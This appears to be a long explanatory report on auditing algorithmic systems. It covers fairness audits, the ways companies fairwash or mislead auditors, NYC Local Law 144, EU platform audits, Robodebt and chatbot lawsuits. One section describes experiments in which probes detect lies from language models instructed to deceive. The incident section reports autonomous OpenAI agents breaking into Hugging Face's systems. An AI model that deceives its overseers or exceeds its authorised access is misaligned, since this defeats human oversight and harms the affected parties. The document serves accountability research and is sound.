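Even this access left important questions unanswered. The city withheld the labels showing who had committed fraud, so the journalists could not calculate error rates by group, as ProPublica had done for COMPAS. Some of their altered records described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child, although synthetic data mostly gave similar results. The city retrained the model every year, and the journalists had only the version from 2020 and 2021. They also had no log of how each person was selected, and Rotterdam chose some people at random or through themed investigations. A woman who lost her benefits after a home visit therefore could not use the audit to prove that the model had selected her for investigation.

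### How much access an audit needs

Companies resist giving access, so it helps to know when an auditor can manage without it. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power in each. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers. They measured computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

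| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
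| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the first audit, the probe estimated the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The small benefit of access makes sense, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can see. She could also calculate this difference with hardly any computing power, so the benefit of a larger probe may have more to do with this experimental design than with fairness audits in general.

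In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured detection by the probability that the probe rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

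The result depends on how well the developer disguises the cheating. In the experiment, the developer substituted an input close to the real one that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. When the researchers dropped the requirement of similar confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

The third audit used a probe to detect lies in language models' replies, using transcripts in which some models had been instructed to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. But on kinds of lies that were not in its training examples, even a probe with full access and the most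 data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. More access or more data sometimes lowered the score on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

The first two audits used tiny models with five input variables and artificial data, so a regulator cannot use the figures to work out how much access it needs to examine a commercial résumé screener. The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar models whose true answers they knew, and no real auditor has such a collection. Goyal and colleagues present the results as a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Their second audit covers only one kind of cheating. The probe detects mismatches between the auditor's queries and the hidden layers, so it would miss a company that sent her queries to a separate, fairer model, because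 the two would match.

### How a company can mislead an auditor

Such a substitution is hard to detect because the company controls what the auditor sees. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies on a single interface the company controls cannot tell an honest model from a manipulated one that meets the fairness standard. More queries do not help, because they all go to the same manipulated model.

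The researchers propose comparing the auditor's results with what ordinary users receive. In their simulation, a model that predicted who had a high income gave women the favourable answer only 0.24 times as often as men, far below the four-fifths guideline. The model passed once the simulated company had changed about 32 percent of women's unfavourable answers on the interface it gave to the auditor. The auditor then checked some answers against the public interface, where she had to guess each person's gender from a first name. Her guesses were right 94.2 percent of the time, so even an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and she could report manipulation only if she found clearly more. With 127 checks out of 750 queries, she detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time, and with about 340 checks, practically always.

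The method fails if the company can recognise the auditor among its users. It also fails if the company supplies the error rate for the auditor's guesses, because the company can exaggerate the rate to explain away the mismatches. She should take the rate from an independent source such as a census.

A mismatch can have causes other than deceit. Researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, which a technical fault could also produce. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider of language models may send requests to a different model because the usual one is overloaded. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for ordinary variation in how honest providers run a model. In the trial, the test kept false alarms within its limit for all 26 ordinary honest services. It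 needed a few hundred requests, costing only cents, to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10 percent of answers.

Auditors also have to make their queries look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send only those to the genuine model. For the same reason, a regulator should test at unannounced times and from accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts.

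A company can also influence which evidence an auditor finds without changing its system. In 2024, Japanese regulators were judging Meta's efforts against scams by searching its public library of advertisements. According to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the team reported finding no scam advertisements on four consecutive days.

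Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted advertisements, but once Meta had cleaned up the searches that regulators used, the results no longer indicated how common scams were elsewhere on its platforms. Outside regulators would have seen only an improvement, and the purpose became clear only from the internal documents. An auditor can make this tactic harder by choosing search terms at random from a long, secret list.

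The third way to mislead an auditor is to give her a plausible but false explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fairwashing*, their word for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They began with a complex model whose rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. A program then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model's decisions, with a penalty for every mistake, every extra rule and any gap between the sexes. The best list agreed with the model in 90.8 percent of cases, but its gap was only 5.8 points. A company could show these rules to people suing it and claim that they honestly summarise how the model works.

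They did the same for individuals. For each of the 2,634 rejected women they examined, the program found rules that gave the correct outcome for her and showed no gap among the people most similar to her. Courts therefore have a strong reason not to accept an explanation merely because it fits the claimant's own case.

An auditor should ask for the 9.2 percent of cases that the rules got wrong and see who is in them. The missing 7 points must come from those cases, because two sets of predictions for the same people can have different gaps only because of the cases in which they disagree. The auditor should also test the rules on new people, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that false explanations tended to fit slightly less well outside the group for which they were made.

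### Fingerprints, sealed logs and zero-knowledge proofs

A company may also alter its model or records after a dispute begins. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file, makes this detectable. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file that matches a good hash. If a vendor deposits the hash of each version with a regulator at launch, an expert can later check that the file the vendor gives to a court is the version it registered. The vendor has to keep the file too, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash.

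Hashes can protect logs in a similar way. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company sends the latest hash to an outsider each day, it cannot later change earlier entries without detection. Each entry should also contain the hash of the model version that produced the decision.

The company could still write a false entry in the first place. Once the log is sealed, an auditor can therefore choose entries at random and rerun them on the registered version. If 5 percent of the entries are false, the probability that 60 random draws include at least one is:

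1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the program gives the same answer every time, or if the log also records the random numbers it used. It also cannot reveal people the company left out of the log. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes that users send the auditor a hash-based commitment to their query when they make it. The company then cannot alter the query before the audit, and the auditor has evidence that the query existed.

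All of this may still require the company to show someone its model and its customers' data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that. It is a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes hashes of its training data and of the finished model's weights.
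2. It publishes a proof that the stated training procedure, applied to that data, produced those weights.
3. The auditor sends a calculation for the company to run, such as the difference in selection rates between men and women.
4. The company runs it on the same data and weights, and returns the answer with a proof that the auditor can check.

If the proofs are valid, the company has not cheated in the training or the calculation. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), but nothing else about the data or weights.

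The proof does not show that the data were true or complete, since a company can publish the hash of a doctored file. It also does not show that the company used this model on its customers. Showing that requires a link to real decisions, such as the users' commitments. The auditor still has to choose the right calculation, because a proof that two groups have equal selection rates does not show whether their error rates are equal or whether anybody suffered harm.

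Model size also limits the use of zero-knowledge proofs. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, a record at the time, but the largest language model that Goyal and colleagues examined is about 1,500 times bigger. The method is fast partly because it measures fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, not from any particular set of people, so it cannot establish, for example, how many women an employer rejected in March. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that regulation does not currently support zero-knowledge proofs. A proof of how Rotterdam's model scored young people in its training data would also have been based on the records of only 52 people under 27.

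## Audits required by law

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model depended on a cooperative city and a mistake in a web page. A law can make audits routine by requiring every organisation that uses a certain kind of system to commission one. Legislators have to decide which systems to cover, what auditors should measure, who pays them and what happens after a bad result.

### New York City's Local Law 144

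New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year, publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use it. These duties fall on the employer even though a vendor usually built the tool, and the employer's auditor typically cannot see the vendor's training data.

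For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result, called the impact ratio, is calculated as in the four-fifths guideline. For a tool that gives scores, she uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. She compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

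Comparing how many men and women score above the median can hide a disparity at the employer's cutoff. Suppose the résumé screener scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the median score is 45. If 510 men and 490 women score above 45, the published ratio is 0.96. But the employer that rejects everyone below 60 might be advancing 300 of the men and only 200 of the women, a ratio of 0.67. The law also doesn't require auditors to compare age groups, so an audit that meets every requirement could miss the screener's penalty for older candidates.

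The employer decides whether the law applies to it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a person's judgement. Of the forty employers that use the invented screener, the one that automatically rejects low scorers is clearly covered, while the one whose recruiter reads every application and ignores the score is not. The employer that uses scores to decide whom to interview first could argue that it is covered or that it is not, and it does not have to explain its decision to anyone.

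### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

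These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use AI in hiring, may have decided its tool is not covered, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

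The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The audits also omitted a fifth of the ratios, as the city allows when a group makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Most of the missing figures were for Indigenous groups, so applicants from those groups can learn nothing from the reports.

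Employers have good reason not to publish a low ratio, because it gives a rejected applicant evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim. An employer that doesn't publish risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination suit can cost far more. Congress or a federal agency could shield employers from liability over audits they publish. More employers would then publish, but applicants could no longer use the audits as evidence, which would defeat much of the purpose. Wright and colleagues describe the threat of EEOC action as one of the forces meant to push employers towards fairer tools. That threat has weakened since the agency began closing charges based only on unintentional discrimination.

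### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they benefit if employers worry about enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

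Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations are real, and the department refused to commit to investigating all of them. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published none, which may include the worst offenders.

The department relied on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, three quarters went to the wrong place, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants who don't know a program exists are also unlikely to complain about it. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work and had not had many complaints. Wright and colleagues believed that the department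 had no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and had rarely used it.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It also has more staff, a division for data analysis, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. It is unclear whether the tougher approach has yet produced a penalty under Local Law 144.

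### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves less discretion over who must be audited. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission names them. As *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains, Article 37 requires each to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform pays for the audit and chooses the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that the Act tries to limit. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous year, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

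The auditor must give one of three opinions, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes from the Act: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. According to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), the platform must then correct the deficiencies and document what it did, but the Act also lets the platform reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes what it did instead. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

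These opinions concern legal duties, which range from keeping a searchable library of advertisements to assessing the risks that a platform poses to children. Failing any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion may reflect a serious danger to users or a defective form. An auditor can also accept a platform's assessment of the risk to teenagers' mental health as diligent without measuring whether any teenager became depressed. These audits are therefore better evidence of breach than of harm or causation. A platform must also keep the documents behind its risk assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. These documents could show what the company knew about a danger and when it knew it.

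The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising library and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The case did not start with an audit, since the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, about a year before platforms published their first audit reports. It is unclear whether an audit finding has contributed to any enforcement case since.

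### Passing an audit that leaves out the hard cases

An auditor can follow a standard in full and still avoid the most important questions. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined audits of software that American crime laboratories use on DNA samples, often mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the sample, the suspect's DNA profile and her own estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software then produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence would be 1,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed as it would be if an unknown person had.

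A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. The board wanted laboratories to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, and to stop using it on the others. Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five reports on a program called STRmix from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland.

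When testing how often the software was right, two of the laboratories gave it the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. New York's own tests used analysts' estimates. The analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which led to some of the software's false negatives. New York's report stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do.

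Relatives share much of their DNA, so mixtures that contain relatives' DNA are more likely to produce false matches. Three of the reports described no test designed for such mixtures. All five audits measured accuracy only on samples from one person, the easiest kind, though the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. Maryland used a single four-person sample to check whether the software gives consistent answers when rerun.

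The laboratories also did not say beforehand what result would count as a failure. Maryland reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. At a false positive rate of 1.3 percent, comparing a sample with 1,000 people who had not contributed to it would wrongly identify about 13 of them as contributors. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might well disagree about whether that is acceptable, but none of the reports mentioned what the people relying on the results needed. No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

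Jin and colleagues nevertheless judged that all five audits could count as compliant, because the standard often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a problem. For example, a laboratory has to address accuracy but does not have to set a minimum. The researchers read each requirement as permissively as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports also predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as following it. The study shows that a laboratory could satisfy the standard without learning where the software fails. But five reports are a small sample, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix, so the study does not show that most such audits are weak or that STRmix is unreliable.

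This makes audit-washing easy. Audit-washing is using a weak audit to make a system look properly checked, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. A laboratory can sincerely tell a judge that it followed a recognised standard, and the judge may look no further. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results. An employer gets the same benefit if it publishes a ratio of 0.96 based on the median while its cutoff produces a ratio of 0.67. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must carry out each test and what the test must include at a minimum. Specifying who does the test matters because some of the reports suggest that the software's developer had done part or all of the laboratory's audit.

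### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before.

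Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditors' visits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was not a lack of skill. Plants in the new system also cut their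 pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

In Gujarat, as in New York and Brussels, the audited company selects and pays the auditor. New York's impact ratios cluster above 0.8, a little like the Gujarat smoke readings that clustered under the limit. Repeat measurements proved that the Gujarat reports were false, but nobody has recalculated New York's published ratios from the original data. The New York cluster could also appear with honest auditors if employers withheld bad results.

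A second audit of the ratio would be easy to arrange. The city could require auditors to keep the data, then have someone else recalculate a random tenth of the ratios. Repeating an audit of whether a platform took reasonable steps to protect children is much harder, because two honest auditors could disagree. The trial also changed several things at once, so its results don't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, which does not yet exist for AI.

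Gujarat's drop in pollution may be harder to reproduce than its honest reporting. Its regulator could shut down a plant that exceeded the limit, so a truthful report had consequences. New York City sets no limit on the impact ratio, so an employer could receive an honest report of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

### The case for auditing AI like company accounts

Khoa Lam and colleagues propose a stricter form of audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), drawing partly on their own work under Local Law 144. In a "criterion audit", the auditor checks a company's claims and documents against criteria fixed in advance, as a financial auditor checks accounts against accounting rules. Each criterion must be something an auditor can verify. "The company calculated selection rates by sex for every vacancy in the past year, using these data" is a better criterion than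 "The company considered bias", because two auditors given the same records should reach the same answer.

Clear criteria would make audits easier to compare and harder for auditors to soften. If an auditor approved a company that had failed a criterion, a regulator or an injured person could point to the mistake. Criteria that named the required samples and error rates would also have prevented several of the gaps in the DNA reports.

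Financial auditors also have a way to decide how much checking is enough. They estimate the inherent risk that a company's figures are wrong, the control risk that its own checks miss the error, and the detection risk that the auditor misses it too:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of approving a company that breaks a rule. If half of similar companies would break it without internal checks, and those checks miss 40 percent of violations, then her detection risk, the chance that her own tests miss a violation, can be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25 percent. If the checks miss 80 percent, the limit falls to 12.5 percent and she has to test more. *Addressing the regulatory gap* notes that the draft EU rules for platform audits asked auditors to consider the same three risks. Accountants can draw on decades of experience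 to estimate how likely a violation is and how likely internal checks are to miss it, but AI auditors largely have to guess.

A more basic objection is that AI auditors lack the broad agreement accountants have on what to measure. Both sides of the dispute over COMPAS calculated correctly from the same table and reached opposite conclusions, so the choice of criteria would have decided an audit's result in advance. Companies would lobby over that choice. Brundage and colleagues, who also take financial auditing as a model, want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming those a company selected. That would let an auditor pursue an unexpected problem, but it would somewhat reduce the consistency that criterion audits are meant to provide. A reasonable compromise is to require every auditor to run a fixed minimum set of tests and allow them to run others.

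Financial auditing also has the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it large fees, until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They don't settle on one, though Gujarat's central fund is an obvious candidate.

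Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her, and at the highest, she can rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Stating the level would make audit-washing harder, because a company could no longer present a brief review of its own documents as a thorough inspection.

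### New duties for AI developers

The newest audit requirements concern the companies that build the most capable models. Illinois passed the first state law to require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies must hire outside auditors by December 31 under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

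These auditors will mainly check safety procedures, such as whether a developer carried out the tests it promised. If someone is later injured, the auditors' reports could help show that a developer ignored its own rules or knew about a fault. But these auditors do not see the hiring records of an employer that uses the developer's model, so a rejected applicant would still need evidence from the employer.

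## Investigations of single incidents and injuries

After a death, a false debt or a break-in, investigators work backwards from that event to try to find out what the AI system did, why, and whether things would have gone differently without it. Auditors following New York City's rules instead compare groups of applicants and don't have to examine any one person's case.

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence, because companies delete old logs and replace their models. In August 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the attorneys general of Iowa and fourteen other states sent OpenAI a list of eleven kinds of material to keep (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The list included everything about the unreleased model involved, earlier intrusions and any concerns over safeguards. Their letter warned that OpenAI could face penalties in court if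 it did not keep this material.

Next, the investigators identify the exact version of the system. For a chatbot, they need the model's weights, the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, the safety filters, the settings, and any web pages the chatbot read. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since 2024, so the transcript of one conversation may leave out part of what the model received.

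The investigators then put the records in chronological order. If a harmful reply came at 11:50 and the company installed a new version at noon, the new version can't have caused it. Finally, they rerun the system on the same inputs and change one thing at a time to test rival explanations.

### What a replay can show

A chatbot usually calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random using those probabilities. Unless the log also contains the random numbers it used, a replay will not recreate the event, but many replays will show how often the system produces that kind of result.

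After a chatbot gives a user a dangerous reply, an investigator can restore the same version and everything it had received up to that point, then generate the next reply 1,000 times. If 30 of the replies are similarly dangerous, the system gives such a reply about 3 percent of the time in that situation, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The log is still the only proof that it did so in the original conversation. A company therefore can't refute the log by producing 1,000 harmless replies, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

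The frequency of dangerous replies is most useful for comparisons. If the investigator removes the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the dangerous replies fall from 30 to 2, the memory probably made the difference (the relative-risk formula used for population studies gives a probability of 93 percent). The frequency also helps to show what the developer could have known. A developer that had tested the same situation 200 times before release would almost certainly have seen at least one dangerous reply, though it would have had to think of the situation first.

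This method tests only one reply, with the rest of the conversation held fixed. If each of 200 replies independently had a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be 87 percent. An investigator can't rerun the whole conversation in the same way, because the user would have responded differently if the replies had been different.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

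Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It began in 2015 and reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but few automated systems have been investigated as thoroughly.

Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. For many of them, the scheme instead divided a year's income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

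Suppose, to simplify, that a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims the benefit for the next 13 fortnights. She is entitled to the full A$6,500. But her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by A$450. The scheme would therefore demand 13 × 450 = A$5,850 from her, although she owed nothing.

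Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed the robodebt scheme for the Royal Commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that students were especially exposed to errors from income averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had warned about averaging in 2017 but thought the government couldn't possibly be doing it.

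*Accountability and justice* reports an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In November 2019, it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Anyone with a person's payslips could recalculate that person's debt, so what the system did, the financial loss and its cause were fairly easy to prove, but it was much harder to prove what officials had known.

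### What Australian officials knew

The government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. The commission could demand evidence, and it obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

The Department of Human Services developed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014, before the scheme began, Social Services received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on at the time.

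Other records helped the Commission judge witnesses' testimony. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) describes the Commission's findings on several senior officials. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that she learned only in January 2017 that the scheme used averaging, but the Commission did not accept this. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, received an email in March 2017 that mentioned the 2014 advice. An email like this can establish precisely when a person knew something, but it is not evidence of what colleagues who did not receive it knew.

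The Commission relied more on inference in its finding about Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. It concluded from the weight of the evidence that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted the scheme and the government needed averaging to achieve the planned savings.

A royal commission can make findings, but it cannot convict anyone or award damages. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its conclusions in March 2026. They were five officials and Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (2026) reports serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015,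 and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It judged that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Forcing people to answer questions helps investigators learn more about what officials knew, but the law often bars prosecutors from using the answers against the person who gave them.

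The evidence seems to have helped the victims more. They settled a class action in 2021, before the Royal Commission, and received about A$112 million the following year. Their lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS notes that the first settlement did not reflect what the Commission uncovered. About 125,000 people registered for a share of the second settlement, which averages A$3,800 each.

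Some of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would make a similar inquiry easier in future. Agencies would attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals and record their reasons if they left draft advice unfinished. The report also recommends publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit such decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman.

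### Chat logs after a death

A chat log can prove almost word for word what a system told someone. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that its makers had designed it to keep him engaged.

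Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to accept the argument and let most of the claims proceed. Judges assume the alleged facts are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case early, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered whether it had.

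Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at the age of 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a California state court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Both sides can check these numbers against the records. The second figure, if correct, may matter more legally because it suggests that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger while the conversations continued.

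In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use. It also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. At that point, both sides' accounts were claims rather than findings.

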